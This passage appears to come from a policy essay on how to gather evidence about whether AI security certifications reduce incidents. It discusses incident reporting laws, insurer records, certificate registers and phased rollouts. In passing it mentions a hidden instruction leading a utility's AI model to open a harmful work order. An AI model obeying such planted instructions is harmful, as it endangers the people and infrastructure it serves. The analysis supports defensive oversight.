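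Selection bias is the main threat, as with the 92% figure for Cyber Essentials. Comparing the same policyholder before and after certification would help, as would comparing companies with identical cover. The data can also mislead if insurers reduce premiums for good security, since applicants then have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Insurers can check which controls were in place by investigating after a claim, the subject of *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019). Researchers could use the results of such investigations to tell whether a certified company had let its controls lapse or had followed the standard and suffered the attack anyway.

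If certified policyholders filed claims as often and for as much money as similar uncertified ones, that would be evidence against the standard. The evidence would be especially strong if investigators found that most certified victims had met every requirement.

### What data exist now

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports. They help identify the kinds of attack that occur, but they can't be used to calculate rates, because nobody knows how many AI systems could have appeared in them. An attack on a small waterworks may also never reach the news.

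California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. They warn that California will still have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort through it.

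New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Both it and California's SB 53 apply to developers of the most capable models, so neither would require the utility to report that its assistant had opened a harmful work order. The incidents SB 53 covers are also severe, such as the theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, so there may be too few to analyse statistically. California's annual summaries will combine and anonymise the reports, which protects the companies but prevents researchers from matching incidents to certificates.

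European law covers more organisations. Since September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's law on the security of essential services, requires water suppliers and others to report significant incidents. The AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but its main rules for those systems start only in December 2027. Each law has its own threshold, and a hidden instruction that the maintenance crew catches in time would probably fall below all of them. The laws also do not require victims to list their security certificates, although regulators could add a question about them to their forms.

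Insurers' records may become less useful as evidence about AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer that excludes AI losses will record few claims for them, even if its customers suffer many. Insurers that cover these losses could make their records far more useful by asking applicants for certificate numbers and recording whether each claim involved an AI system.

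### What standards could require from the start

Researchers first need to know what each certificate covers. In April, Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen, received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the use of AI in software development, consulting and "internal organizational processes" (Auditdata, 2026). It cites version 02 of the Statement of Applicability but lists no AI system. AWS's certificate lists four services, so a laboratory would know which services to test but not which versions.

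A certificate can be hard to trace. Tesseract Academy (2026), a consultancy, downloaded the public register of 2,921 organisations accredited by the British accreditation body UKAS and found no entry containing "42001", nine months after BSI had announced its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. A researcher who relied on the register would have concluded that no British certification body was accredited for the standard.

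The owner of an AI security scheme could avoid these problems by publishing a register that software can read. For each certificate, it would list:

- the holder's legal identity and the AI systems in scope;
- the version of each model and a hash of its settings;
- the dates of issue, suspension and withdrawal;
- the number of attacks attempted and the number that succeeded, by type of attack;
- the laboratory, the testers' time budget and any earlier failed attempts.

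Companies might object that publishing test results would help attackers. The scheme could publish success rates by broad type of attack, keep the attack documents secret, and delay results until the company has had time to fix a serious flaw. Researchers could see the details under a confidentiality agreement. Some risk would remain, but customers cannot compare certified products without published results.

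The scheme should also define which AI incidents are reportable and require certificate holders to report all of them while their certificates are valid. To prevent holders from hiding incidents, the scheme could withdraw certificates for concealing an incident but not for reporting one honestly. Researchers would still have to collect the same data from a comparison group, perhaps through a regulator or an insurer.

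Timing matters most where a standard becomes compulsory. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If a government applies such a standard to everyone on the same day, it leaves no comparison group. It could instead measure how well organisations' systems resist attack, then phase in the standard over two or three years, in random order within each industry. Organisations at greatest risk could be exempt from the random ordering and go first. The others would have to wait, but certification bodies will probably have too few qualified auditors to certify everyone at once.
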